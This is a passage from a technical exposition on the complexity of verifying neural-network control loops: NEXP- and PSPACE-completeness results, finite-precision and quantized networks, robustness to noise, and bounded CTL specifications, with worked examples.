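The number 0.859375 is at least 3/4, so its first base-4 digit is 3 and the first symbol is 1. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 3 removes this digit and shifts the others forward, which gives 4 × 0.859375 − 3 = 0.4375, or 0.13 in base 4. This encodes the rest of the tape, 01. Adding the 1 back at the front reverses the calculation and gives (0.4375 + 3)/4 = 0.859375. Reading, removing or adding a symbol takes the same few operations however long the tape is.

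Because the head can move both ways, the loop's state contains two such numbers. The first coordinate, x₁, stores the cells to the left of the head, starting with the nearest. The second, x₂, stores the cell under the head and everything to its right. A move to the right takes the first digit of x₂ and puts the newly written digit in front of x₁. For example, take a machine that replaces every 0 by 1 and every 1 by 0 as it moves right. It starts on the tape 101, with zeros in all other cells:

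| Step | x₁ | x₁ in base 4 | x₂ | x₂ in base 4 | Symbol read | Symbol written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3333 | 0.111… | 0.8646 | 0.313111… | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3333 | 0.111… | 0.4583 | 0.13111… | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8333 | 0.3111… | 0.8333 | 0.3111… | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4583 | 0.13111… | 0.3333 | 0.111… | | |

After three steps, x₁ contains the digits 1, 3, 1, so the three cells hold 010. This machine needs only one state. If a machine has more states, x₂ begins with a few extra digits that record the current one. The third coordinate is working space, and the fourth is the validity flag described below.

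Ordinary binary would not work for two reasons. The expansions 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number, so two different tapes would have the same code. Also, the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½, and a ReLU network can compute only continuous functions. With the digits 1 and 3, a valid number is at most ½ if its first digit is 1 and at least ¾ if it is 3. The network can use the gap between ½ and ¾ to rise gradually from one answer to the other:

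lead(x) = 1 + 8·ReLU(x − ½) − 8·ReLU(x − ¾).

This is exactly 1 for every x up to ½ and exactly 3 from ¾ onwards. The idea goes back to Siegelmann and Sontag, and Bazille and colleagues used base 5 for a similar purpose. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, a companion paper by Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), gives another reason for choosing 1 and 3, which is that 0 remains free to mark a missing digit. In base 4, the number 0.859375 has only zeros after its third digit, so it encodes only the three cells of 101. The table starts from 0.8646 instead, because that tape continues with the symbol 0, whose digit is 1.

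### From one rule to a whole machine

The network also has to select the right rule for the current state and symbol. A simple way is to compute a switch s for each rule, which is 1 if the rule applies and 0 if it doesn't. If v is the new value of a coordinate under this rule, then

ReLU(v + s − 1)

equals v when the switch is 1 and 0 when it is 0, because v lies between 0 and 1. Adding up these terms over all the rules gives the coordinate's new value. Such a network needs several neurons per rule, so its width grows with the machine.

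Bournez and colleagues stay within width 4 by spreading the work over many narrow layers. They use an earlier paper's result that a network of width 3 can carry out one machine step exactly on valid codes. That paper left some technical points implicit, so the preprint gives a new derivation, but it is incomplete as written. It splits a machine step into operations that each change one of the two tape numbers using only that number, and no sequence of such operations can move a symbol from one half of the tape to the other. The exact width therefore depends on the earlier theorem, or on details that someone still has to write out. NEXP-completeness for ReLU networks in general depends on neither, because the wide network with switches is enough to prove it.

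### Why an approximate simulation fails

Networks that approximate a function closely are easier to build than exact ones, but small errors grow in this loop because each shift multiplies the tape number, and any error in it, by 4. After ten shifts, an error of 10⁻⁶ has grown by a factor of 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 to about 1, the full range of the coordinate. To remain accurate for k shifts, the network would need a precision of about 4⁻ᵏ, so it would have to grow with the horizon. But in a reduction for binary T, the network must have polynomial size while the number of steps is exponential.

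Digital computers prevent this buildup by restoring every signal to a clean 0 or 1. Bournez and colleagues point out that the tape number cannot be corrected this way. Two tapes that agree on their first m symbols have codes at most 4⁻ᵐ apart, so different valid codes can be arbitrarily close together. Rounding could not distinguish an error from a different symbol far down the tape.

The earlier paper, *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2025), describes a single fixed network, of width at most 12, that can approximate any continuous piecewise-affine function with rational coefficients on a cube. The starting state contains the input, a description of the function and the desired accuracy, and the loop runs for as many steps as that accuracy requires. The result applies to all real inputs, including those that encode no tape. But it guarantees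 only an approximate output after a number of steps chosen for one function and accuracy, while the reachability proof needs exact values over exponentially many steps.

### Starting points that encode no tape

The starting region of a reachability problem is a polyhedron, and almost none of the numbers in it are valid codes. Half of the numbers between 0 and 1 have 1 or 3 as their first base-4 digit, and about one in a million have 1 or 3 for each of their first 20 digits. The valid codes form a set like the Cantor set, with infinitely many points but total length zero.

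Given an invalid number, the simulator may behave in ways the Turing machine never would. For x = 0.625, which is 0.22 in base 4, lead(x) is 2, halfway between the digits for the two symbols. The network then blends what it would do for a 0 with what it would do for a 1, and the result might lie in the target. The answer to the reachability question would then be yes even though the machine never accepts.

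No added network can first turn every starting point in a convex region into a valid code unless it gives them all the same code. Suppose the network, which computes a continuous map, sends two of the points to different valid codes. The region contains the straight line between the points, and the output changes continuously along it. At the first digit where the codes differ, one has a 1 and the other a 3, so the output passes through numbers with a 2 in that place, which are invalid.

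The construction by Bournez and colleagues detects invalid numbers instead of repairing them. It uses an error gadget that one applies to z = 4x:

err(z) = ReLU(3 − z − ReLU(5 − 2z − ReLU(2 − z + ReLU(1 − z)))).

Here are its values for one number with each possible first digit, worked out from the innermost ReLU outwards:

| z | First digit of x | Innermost ReLU | Second ReLU | Third ReLU | err(z) |
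|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gadget returns 0 exactly when z is between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4. Its output falls from 1 to 0 as z goes from 0 to 1, and forms a tent with a peak of ½ between 2 and 3.

At every step, before the simulator changes anything, the network applies this gadget to the first digit of x₁ and to the first tape digit of x₂. A similar gadget measures how far the state digits are from those of any real state. If e is the largest of the three errors, the fourth coordinate f becomes

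f + ReLU(e − f),

which is the larger of f and e. This flag starts at 0 and can never fall. The target requires the machine to be in its accepting state with the flag still at 0, so a run that has ever read an invalid digit can't reach it, whatever the simulator does afterwards.

Bournez and colleagues illustrate the flag with two values of x₁. The value 1/3 is 0.111… in base 4. Its first digit gives z = 4/3 and no error, and if x₂ is valid too, the flag stays at 0 for the whole run. The value 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4, which encodes no tape, even though a computer can store 1/8 exactly in three bits. Its first digit gives z = ½ and an error of ½, so the flag rises to ½ in the first step and never drops below that.

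The check must go digit by digit, because no finite ReLU network outputs 0 on exactly the valid codes. Such a network outputs 0 on finitely many intervals and isolated points, whereas the valid codes are infinitely many separate points. The simulator already shifts each digit to the front before the machine reads it, so a small gadget that checks only the first digit is enough.

Digits that never reach the front are not checked, so a starting number with a 2 in its 50th place may reach the target in 20 steps with the flag at 0. But changing every unread digit to 1 gives a valid tape on which the machine passes through the same states and accepts after the same number of steps. So some starting point reaches the target exactly when the machine accepts some tape within the time limit.

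### The lower bound

Bournez and colleagues prove NEXP-hardness by a reduction from succinct 3-SAT. The input to ordinary 3-SAT lists every clause, while the input to succinct 3-SAT is a Boolean circuit that takes the number of a clause and outputs that clause, so a short input can describe an exponentially long formula. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1986 that this kind of compression can turn NP-complete problems into NEXP-complete ones.

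One can turn such a circuit into a Turing machine that reads a truth assignment from its tape. The machine goes through all the clause numbers, runs the circuit to find each clause, looks up the values of its three variables on the tape, and accepts if every clause is true. The machine is not much larger than the circuit because it generates the clauses one at a time and doesn't need to contain the formula.

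Suppose the formula has 2²⁰ variables, about a million, and clause numbers have 40 bits. An assignment takes about a million cells, so the lookups for one clause need several million moves. Checking all 2⁴⁰ clauses takes on the order of 2⁶³ moves, plus the work of running the circuit. Even with a generous allowance for that work, the horizon has fewer than 100 binary digits. In unary, it would be far longer than the circuit's description, and the reduction would no longer take polynomial time.

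The starting region is a box that fixes the state digits of x₂ to those of the machine's initial state, sets the working space and the flag to 0, and leaves everything else free. This includes the left half of the tape, which does not matter if the machine never moves left of its first cell. This single box contains the codes of all assignments, 2 to the power 2²⁰ of them in the example. Some point of the box leads to the target within the horizon exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

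As with two-counter programs, the network can be the same for every instance. If the loop simulates a universal Turing machine, the description of the machine to imitate is a fixed string of digits at the start of x₂, and only the box and the horizon differ between instances. Because a fixed network has a fixed list of affine pieces, the hardness result also covers continuous piecewise-affine maps given as lists of pieces, the kind that Bazille and colleagues studied, at least with four state variables.

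The same method gives the other two results. When T is written in unary, the source problem is whether a machine accepts some input within T steps, which is NP-complete. When there is no horizon, the source problem is whether a machine halts on an empty tape, and the starting region can be a single point.

### The upper bound

The certificates from the unary case also prove membership in NEXP. One such certificate records the activation pattern at every step. For a network with 10 ReLUs and a horizon of 2²⁰, this takes about ten million bits, although the horizon takes only 21 bits to write. Checking the pattern means solving a linear program with one copy of the network per step. The program is exponentially large, and solving it takes time polynomial in its size, so the check runs in exponential time, as membership in NEXP requires.

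Bournez and colleagues use the starting point as the certificate. If the linear program has a solution, it has one whose number of digits is polynomial in the program's size, as in Sälzer and Lange's argument for a single step. With T in binary, this length is exponential in the input size. In the preprint's main text, the verifier guesses the starting point "in time polynomial in the input size", but in the appendix it may take exponential time to guess exponentially many digits. The appendix is correct, because a starting point that encodes an arbitrary assignment for a million variables needs about a million base-4 digits, and no short number can replace it in general. The theorem still holds because NEXP allows certificates of exponential length.

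The algorithm then simulates the loop exactly. Each pass through the network adds a polynomial number of digits to the coordinates, so after exponentially many steps the coordinates have at most exponentially many digits. Each step therefore takes at most exponential time, and the total running time is still exponential.

Since NP is strictly smaller than NEXP, the binary problem lies outside NP, and therefore outside P. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without relying on the conjecture that P and NP differ, which the same claim for unary horizons depends on. It also means that no scheme of short, quickly checkable certificates covers all unsafe loops, even if the certificates summarize a long run instead of listing its steps. When T is in unary, every unsafe loop has such a certificate in the form of a starting state of polynomial length.

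### One starting state or a region

If there is only one starting state, exact simulation decides the question in exponential time without any guessing. Bournez and colleagues describe the same distinction for Turing machines. When T is written in binary, deciding whether a machine accepts a given input within T steps is EXPTIME-complete, and deciding whether it accepts some input within T steps is NEXP-complete.

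Their reduction corresponds to the second problem, because the starting point that encodes the input can be anywhere in a region. They state no EXPTIME result for networks with a single starting state, but one follows in the same way. Exact simulation gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, the starting point must be a number of polynomial length that encodes the given tape. If the tape continues with zeros forever, its code ends in repeating 1s in base 4, so it can be written as a short fraction. Any exponential-time computation therefore corresponds to a run of the loop from a single starting point with a short description.

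| Horizon | One starting state | A region of starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Unary | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Binary | EXPTIME-complete | NEXP-complete |
| None | Undecidable | Undecidable |

How much harder a region makes the problem has not been proved for either of the first two rows. If P equals NP, then EXPTIME equals NEXP too. But P is known to be strictly smaller than EXPTIME, so with T in binary, even the problem with one starting state has no polynomial-time algorithm, and in the worst case no algorithm is much faster than running the loop.

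Exact simulation also takes much more computation than the number of steps suggests. A controller that runs 100 times a second for a year takes about 3.2 billion steps. If its state gains one binary digit per step, as the vehicle's speed does, the last states have over three billion digits each, and all the states together have about 5 × 10¹⁸. At 64 digits per operation and a billion operations a second, processing them would take about two and a half years. A real controller instead rounds its numbers to a limited number of digits, and the problem then drops to PSPACE, for reasons given in the next section.

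### Approximating the worst output

Many verification tools compute bounds on an output instead of answering yes or no. Bournez and colleagues consider the smallest output that the loop produces over all permitted starts and all steps up to T. They state that even approximating this minimum to within any fixed error below ¼ is as hard as reachability, so it is NP-hard with T in unary, NEXP-hard with T in binary, and undecidable without a horizon. Their argument is one sentence that refers to a gap construction based on the flag.

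For a single valid starting state, one can add an output that is 0 when the machine is in its accepting state and 1 otherwise. The smallest output is then 0 if the machine accepts and 1 if it doesn't, so an estimate with an error below ¼ is enough to tell whether it accepts. Approximation is therefore undecidable without a horizon and EXPTIME-hard with T in binary.

When the starting states form a region, the flag may be too small to create such a gap. If z is 2.01, the first digit is invalid but the flag rises only to 0.01. A run from an invalid start might end in the accepting state with the flag barely above 0. The exact test would reject this run, but estimating the smallest output would not distinguish it from a valid one. A proof would have to show either that such runs never occur or that a modified flag eventually becomes large on all of them.

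In the companion paper, Bournez and colleagues deal with this difficulty for a network that evaluates a 3-SAT formula. The input is one real number whose first n base-4 digits encode the truth values of n variables. The layers that evaluate the m clauses can magnify small input differences by a factor that grows like 4 raised to a multiple of mn, so an input slightly off a valid code can produce completely wrong clause values. They therefore introduce a small piecewise-affine map and apply it n times before evaluating the clauses. The result is 0 only very close to the 2ⁿ valid codes, and the map's slope is steep enough that the error elsewhere survives the later layers.

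The gap in the output then comes from the known result that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a fixed share of the clauses. Approximating the smallest output is therefore NP-hard for networks of width 4 with arbitrary inputs between 0 and 1. The single-layer network from the reduction by Sälzer and Lange also has such a gap, but its width grows with the formula. The companion paper's method checks a fixed number of digits with a network whose depth grows with that number. A horizon written in binary involves exponentially many digits, which a network of polynomial size cannot check in one pass, so NEXP-hardness of approximation over a region has not yet been fully proved.

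## Finite precision and noise

A computer stores each state variable with a limited number of bits. A loop with d state variables of b bits each has at most 2ᵇᵈ states, so any longer run must repeat a state. The current state determines the next, so the run then repeats the same cycle forever. Reachability without a horizon is therefore decidable for such loops, and is PSPACE-complete.

### Running the loop until it repeats

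With exact numbers, a simulation of the vehicle that approaches the bend at 20 m/s never ends. A finite-precision version stores position and speed in ten bits each, as multiples of 1/8 from 0 to 127.875. It rounds every result down and keeps any position beyond the range at 127.875. The speeds are then 20, 15, 12.5, 11.25, 10.625, 10.25, 10.125 and 10, and then stay at 10. The position reaches 127.875 at step 11, so the state at step 12 is the same as at step 11. No unsafe state has occurred by then, so twelve steps of simulation are enough to prove that the finite-precision version is safe forever.

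An algorithm can count steps and stop after 2ᵇᵈ of them, so it doesn't need to store the visited states. With d = 4 variables of b = 16 bits each, there are 2⁶⁴ states, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The current state takes 64 bits and the step counter another 64. For a region of starting states, the algorithm can check each start in turn, reusing the same memory, with 64 more bits to record the current start. The total is 24 bytes, plus the working space for evaluating the network. The memory is polynomial in the length of the input, provided that b counts towards that length, so the problem is in PSPACE.

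The running time is much worse. At a billion steps per second, 2⁶⁴ steps from a single starting state take about 584 years. Marking every visited state would avoid repeating work for different starting states, but at one bit per state the marks would take up 2.3 exabytes. Adding a fifth 16-bit variable multiplies the number of states by 65,536.

### A network as a machine with limited memory

The proof of the lower bound starts with any machine that uses s memory cells, where s is polynomial in the length of its input. Each cell contains a symbol, and the cell under the head also contains the machine's internal state, so a cell has a fixed number k of possible contents. The loop has a state variable x(i, v) for every cell i and content v. This variable is 1 if cell i contains v, and 0 otherwise.

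The new content of a cell depends only on the old contents of that cell and its two neighbors. The controller therefore has one ReLU for every cell i and every combination of contents p, q and r:

ReLU(x(i−1, p) + x(i, q) + x(i+1, r) − 2).

The output is 1 if the three cells contain p, q and r, and 0 otherwise. The new value of x(i, v) is the sum of these outputs over all combinations that lead to v. Beyond either end of the memory, the formula uses a fixed border symbol. The target is the set of states in which the variables for accepting contents add up to 1.

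A machine with two symbols, three internal states and 100 cells has k = 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 possible contents per cell. The loop that simulates it has 800 one-bit state variables and a single hidden layer of 100 × 8³ = 51,200 ReLUs. All intermediate values are whole numbers between −2 and 3, so even a very coarse number format represents them exactly. Every problem in PSPACE has a machine of this kind that solves it, so reachability for finite-precision loops is PSPACE-hard, even from a single starting state.

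Such loops can take exponentially long to reach their target. A network can add 1 to a binary number with digits x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, starting from the lowest. It starts with the carry c₀ = 1 and computes, for each digit,

cᵢ₊₁ = ReLU(xᵢ + cᵢ − 1), new xᵢ = xᵢ + cᵢ − 2cᵢ₊₁.

For 011, the carries are 1, 1 and 0, and the result is 100. With 64 digits, this takes 64 ReLUs, not counting neurons that only copy values between layers. A loop that starts at all 0s first reaches all 1s after 2⁶⁴ − 1 steps.

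### Two variables with many bits

The proof above uses many variables with one bit each. In the journal version of their paper, Bazille and colleagues prove PSPACE-completeness with few variables and many bits. The input is a continuous piecewise-affine map on the d-dimensional unit cube, two polyhedral regions, and a precision ε = 2⁻ⁿ, with n in unary. The problem is to decide whether some point of the first region ever reaches the second when the loop rounds down to precision ε after every step. This is PSPACE-complete for every d ≥ 2, and so is the control problem of deciding whether every starting point reaches the target.

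Their lower-bound proof encodes a machine's tape as two numbers, much like the base-4 encoding in the previous section. The machine never uses more cells than its input occupies, so a polynomial number of digits is enough for every tape that can occur. Rounding to that many digits leaves the valid codes unchanged, so the simulation stays exact.

The proof of the upper bound needs a small correction. The proof divides the cube into cells of side ε and looks for a path from cell to cell, allowing a move whenever some point of one cell maps into another. This allows moves that the rounded loop cannot make. For example, with the map min(1, x + 0.01) and ε = 1/64, the rounded loop starting from 0 computes 0.01, rounds it down to 0 and stays there forever. But other points of the first cell map into the second, and so on, so the cells form a path from 0 to 1. Allowing only the move that starts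 from each cell's grid point repairs the proof without changing the theorem.

With finite precision, having a region of starting states matters only when the horizon is in unary:

| Horizon | One starting state | A region of starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Unary | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Binary | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| None | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The last two rows agree because the horizon 2ᵇᵈ, which covers every possible run, takes only bd + 1 binary digits to write. All entries assume that the input is at least as long as the number of bits per variable. If the input instead gives that number in binary, a state can be exponentially longer than the input. The same arguments then show that reachability without a horizon is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory.

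Agents that use software tools show the same tradeoff between many small variables and a few large ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that deciding the safety of one fixed agent can be PSPACE-complete even with trivial tools. One of its theorems covers agents with a fixed number of bits per value and a growing window, and another covers agents with a window of length 1 and growing values.

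### Quantized networks in a single pass

Engineers often quantize a network before deploying it, storing and processing its numbers with few bits, typically 4 to 8. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) describe the arithmetic in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*. A neuron computes its weighted sum in whole numbers, divides by a power of two, rounds down, and limits the result to between 0 and some maximum. If the divisor is 8, the sums 48 to 55 all give 6, and 56 gives 7. Rounding turns the ReLU's straight line into a staircase, whose number of steps can be exponential in the number of bits. Methods based on linear programming therefore become very inefficient, because they rely on a small number of straight pieces.

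A property verified for an exact network may not hold when the network runs in finite precision. Jia and Rinard, cited by Henzinger and colleagues, found inputs that fool the floating-point version of a network even though a verifier had proved the exact version robust against such inputs.

Their main theorem is that verifying a single pass through a quantized network, with no loop, is PSPACE-hard if the specification is a bit-vector formula. Such a formula can compare numbers and combine them bit by bit with "and", "or" and "not". The input gives the bit-widths in binary, so a short instance can involve numbers with exponentially many bits.

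The reduction starts from quantified Boolean formulas, such as "for all p and q there is an r such that …". Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. The choice of r for each p and q is a truth table with four entries, which fit into one four-bit number. With k variables under "for all", the table has 2ᵏ entries, but writing this width in binary takes only k + 1 digits. One bitwise operation then handles all 2ᵏ cases at once. Bitwise operations treat each bit position separately, and deciding whether a bit-vector formula that uses only these operations has a solution is only NP-complete. A network's additions connect the positions through carries. For example, if 3x is 1111 in binary, x must be 0101, which lists the values of q when p and q run through 00, 01, 10 and 11.

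Henzinger and colleagues conclude that quantized networks are harder to verify than exact ones. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) dispute this reading in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*. They point out that the 2020 theorem gives only a lower bound, and that it uses a richer specification language than the NP-completeness result for exact networks. Their own results for a single pass are as follows:

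| Network and number format | Linear constraints | Bit-vector constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already stored in the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point, width in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point, width in binary, constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point, width in binary, any exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

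The first row covers a network that already runs on its hardware. The input itself is a certificate, because it has no more bits than the format allows and can be checked with one pass through the network. PSPACE-hardness therefore requires both a bit-vector specification and a bit-width written in binary. Alsmann and colleagues consider the second condition realistic too, since a network may come with a recommended bit-width written as an ordinary number.

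The proof of the PSPACE upper bound uses an automaton that reads the exponentially long numbers one bit at a time, starting with the lowest. The automaton stores only the carries, an activation pattern, some rounding information and the current position, all of which fit in polynomial memory. This construction fails for general floating-point numbers, because adding two of them requires first shifting one by the difference of their exponents, and the automaton would have to store all the bits in between.

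The part of the table on linear constraints with a width in binary needs a fuller proof. The argument relies on linear programs having short solutions, but a linear program for the exact network leaves out rounding. For example, a network that divides x by 3, multiplies the result by 3 and subtracts x always outputs 0 in exact arithmetic. In fixed-point arithmetic that rounds down, its output for x = 1 is slightly negative, so the target y < 0 is reachable even though the linear program has no solution.

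Verifying a single pass and verifying a loop can both be PSPACE-hard, but for different reasons. A controller with 8-bit weights and a linear specification falls in the first row of the table, so checking one step is NP-complete. Repeating the step without a limit makes the problem PSPACE-complete, even without bit-vector formulas or exponentially long numbers.

### Decision trees and the growth of digits

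For some control loops, verification with a time limit is in PSPACE even with exact numbers. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina et al., 2023) gives an example. The controller is a decision tree in which each inner node compares one state variable with a constant and each leaf contains an action. In the simplest plant, each step just adds the action to the state. The problem is to decide whether every run reaches a goal set without first entering an error set. With polyhedral sets and rational numbers, this is PSPACE-complete if there is a time limit and undecidable otherwise.

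A decision tree can execute a two-counter program directly. The state is again (pc, c₀, c₁), and the tree first tests pc to find the current line. For INC(0), the leaf contains (1, 1, 0). On line 4 of the six-line program from the section on unlimited horizons, the tree also tests whether c₁ is 0. If it is, the leaf contains (−2, 0, 0), which takes the program back to line 2.

The theorem can hold only if the input encodes the time limit in binary (unless PSPACE equals coNP), though its statement does not specify the encoding. If the limit were in unary, a "no" answer would have a short certificate, namely the leaves that a failing run visits. A linear program can check this certificate, so the bounded problem would be in coNP.

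When the step limit is written in binary, a run can be exponentially long, but its numbers stay short, like the counters in the previous section. Summing T actions adds only about log T digits to the state. The numbers in the conditions on the starting state also grow by only about log T digits, because each test compares one coordinate of that state with a constant minus the sum so far. So if some starting state leads to a failing run, one with polynomially many digits does too, and an algorithm can follow its run in polynomial memory.

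Hardness does not require many digits either. The state can have one variable for each cell of a machine's memory, one for the position of the head and one for the machine's internal state. The tree tests the head's position, the internal state and the symbol in the cell under the head, and each leaf adds the differences between the new and old values.

A ReLU loop can also multiply its state at every step, and this makes its numbers far longer:

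| Steps | Binary digits after adding 1 per step, starting from 1 | Binary digits after multiplying by 4 per step, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 2,000,001 |

Bazille and colleagues show that the length of the numbers in a piecewise-affine map grows at most linearly with the number of steps. For a map with two variables, ten regions and 8-bit coefficients, their formula allows at most 722 more digits per step. A horizon written in binary allows exponentially many steps, so a loop that repeatedly multiplies can use exponentially many digits. This is why the problem is NEXP-complete for exact ReLU networks but PSPACE-complete for these decision trees. Schilling's 2023 slides list the bounded-step case for ReLU networks as an open question.

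### Reachability under small noise

Rounding changes the state in a fixed way at every step, whereas noise changes it unpredictably. According to *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems* (Asarin and Bouajjani, 2001), researchers had long suspected that undecidability occurs only in systems that react to infinitely small disturbances, and so never in real ones. To test a version of this idea, the paper studies systems in which noise can move the state by any distance less than ε after every step. The noise is nondeterministic, not random, so a target counts as reachable if some sequence of disturbances leads there. The question is then whether the target is reachable for every ε greater than 0.

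Two one-variable loops, both starting at 0 with target 1, show the difference this can make. Without noise, the loop x → x stays at 0, but noise can push the state up by up to ε at every step, so it can reach 1 for every ε > 0. The loop x → x/2 halves the accumulated disturbance at every step, so the state stays below 2ε and never reaches 1 if ε is at most ½.

Asarin and Bouajjani call a system robust if arbitrarily small noise makes no additional points reachable. The second loop meets this definition for the target 1, but the first does not. The vehicle that starts at 20 m/s also meets it. Even if noise changes its position and speed by up to 0.4 at every step, the vehicle is still short of the bend at step 3 and stays below 12 m/s from then on.

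Reachability is decidable for robust piecewise-affine systems. The proof divides a bounded state space into cells of side δ and allows a move between two cells if some point of the first maps to within δ of the second. If no path of cells leads to the target, then noise smaller than δ can't lead there either. An algorithm can try smaller and smaller cells until no path remains, so unreachability under sufficiently small noise is semi-decidable. In a robust system, this search can run alongside a noise-free simulation, and one of the two must stop. Without robustness, both can run forever, as they do for the loop x → x when the target is 1 and the starting point is 0.

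Adding noise does not by itself make the problem decidable. Asarin and Bouajjani prove this by adding a height h to a loop that simulates a Turing machine. The run ends if the machine halts, and the loop jumps to the target if h ever falls to 1. The height starts at 2 and the loop never changes it, so without noise the target is never reached. Noise of size ε can lower h by almost ε per step, so h can reach 1 after a little more than 1/ε steps if the machine is still running. If the machine eventually halts, it does so before h can reach 1 when ε is small enough. The target is therefore reachable under arbitrarily small noise exactly when the machine runs forever, which no algorithm can decide. Noise also changes which answers an algorithm can always confirm, from "yes" without noise to "no" with arbitrarily small noise.

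*A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) reports that Henzinger and Raskin defined robustness differently for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, and that the main undecidability results still held under their definition.

Decidability also does not bound the running time, because the search may need extremely small cells. Blanc and Bournez (2023) therefore quantify robustness in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*. They require that noise of size 2 to the power −q(n), for some polynomial q, not change the reachability answer for any two points whose descriptions have length at most n. Reachability is then in PSPACE if the map is computable in polynomial time and stretches small distances by at most a bounded factor.

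Asarin and Bouajjani show that a system with noise of size Cδ can follow every path through cells of side δ, where C depends on the number of variables and on how much the map stretches distances. For four variables and a map that at most doubles distances, C is 7. Suppose noise of size 2⁻¹³ makes no difference to such a loop on the unit cube. Cells of side 2⁻¹⁶ are then small enough, and there are 2⁶⁴ of them, as many as the states of four 16-bit variables. An algorithm can search them for a path in polynomial memory, by Savitch's theorem.

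Blanc (2026) proves the matching lower bound in a preprint, *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, which shows that the problem is PSPACE-complete under some additional conditions. Blanc and Bournez also have a result for P, but this result requires robustness with respect to the time or length of runs instead of precision.

### The objection that real systems are not exact

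Blanc and Bournez write that one can informally see undecidability as "an artifact of the theory, that always assumes exactness". This is true of the undecidability proofs for piecewise-affine maps on a bounded range, because those proofs encode an unlimited tape in the digits of a few numbers, and no sensor or processor has unlimited digits.

Even without the artifact, verification may be just as infeasible. Four variables in the usual 64-bit format have up to 2²⁵⁶ states, about 10⁷⁷. Theorists expect that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for PSPACE-complete problems, and the binary counter shows that a small network can pass through every state before it reaches the target. For a fixed number of variables and bits, 2ᵇᵈ is a constant and complexity theory gives no lower bound on the time, so a particular loop may be easy to verify. The vehicle with 20 bits has about a million states,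 which a laptop can check one by one.

In a real system, only the controller is digital, but the objection also assumes that the whole loop has finite precision. The tree that executes a two-counter program needs only the line number and one bit per counter to tell whether that counter is zero, and its actions are small whole numbers. Very few bits are enough for such a controller, yet reachability is undecidable because the plant adds up the actions without limit.

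A physical plant's state is bounded but not restricted to grid points. If the plant is the map min(1, x + 0.01) from above, the rounded model never leaves 0, while the plant reaches 1 after 100 steps. As with the networks that imitate the pendulum, an engineer has to bound the model's error at every step, and a finite search can then treat that error as noise.

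## Environments with choices and temporal specifications

A state can have several possible successors, for example because of noise or because a pilot may carry out an instruction briskly or gently. In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2020), Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues studied memoryless ReLU controllers in such environments, and they gave full proofs in the journal version of the same name (2021). The environment has at most b possible responses to each action, and each response has its own piecewise-affine function for the next state. A starting state therefore leads to a tree of runs with up to bᵏ branches after k steps.

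Suppose that in each second the road under the vehicle is either flat or sloping, and that a slope adds 1 m/s to the speed. A start at 20 m/s then has eight possible runs of three steps:

| Road in seconds 1 and 2 | Position at step 3 | Speed at step 3 (second 3 flat / sloping) | Unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, flat | 47.5 | 11.25 / 12.25 | No |
| Flat, sloping | 48.5 | 11.75 / 12.75 | No |
| Sloping, flat | 49 | 11.5 / 12.5 | No |
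| Sloping, sloping | 50 | 12 / 13 | Yes, both |

### Bounded CTL

A specification for such a system has to say which runs it is about. Computation tree logic (CTL) does this with two quantifiers, E for "on some run" and A for "on every run". Akintunde and colleagues combine them with X, which stands for "next". EXᵏφ means that φ holds after k steps on some run, and AXᵏφ means that it holds after k steps on every run. The basic statements are strict linear inequalities about the state. For the vehicle, "safe" is the formula p < 50 ∨ v < 12, where ∨ means "or". These formulas have the following values at 20 m/s:

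| Formula | In words | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AX³ safe | The vehicle is safe at step 3 on every run | False |
| EX³ safe | The vehicle is safe at step 3 on some run | True |
| EX AX² safe | For some road in second 1, the vehicle is safe at step 3 whatever follows | True (flat) |
| AX² EX safe | Whatever the first two seconds bring, some road in second 3 leaves the vehicle safe | False (sloping, sloping) |

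Safety over the whole horizon is AX¹ safe ∧ AX² safe ∧ … ∧ AXᵏ safe, where ∧ means "and". The usual abbreviation is AGᵏ safe. A system satisfies a formula if the formula holds at every permitted starting state.

Full CTL also has operators with no step limit, such as AF, which means "on every run, eventually". Akintunde and colleagues store a Turing machine's tape in two state variables to prove that verification with these operators is undecidable, even if the environment never has a choice. They therefore concentrate on bounded CTL, where every temporal operator specifies a number of steps, written in unary.

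Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* that classical model checking for CTL takes only polynomial time. The time is polynomial in the size of an input that lists all of the system's states and transitions. Here the input is a network and a few functions, and the tree they generate can be exponentially larger.

### A bad state is still easy to certify

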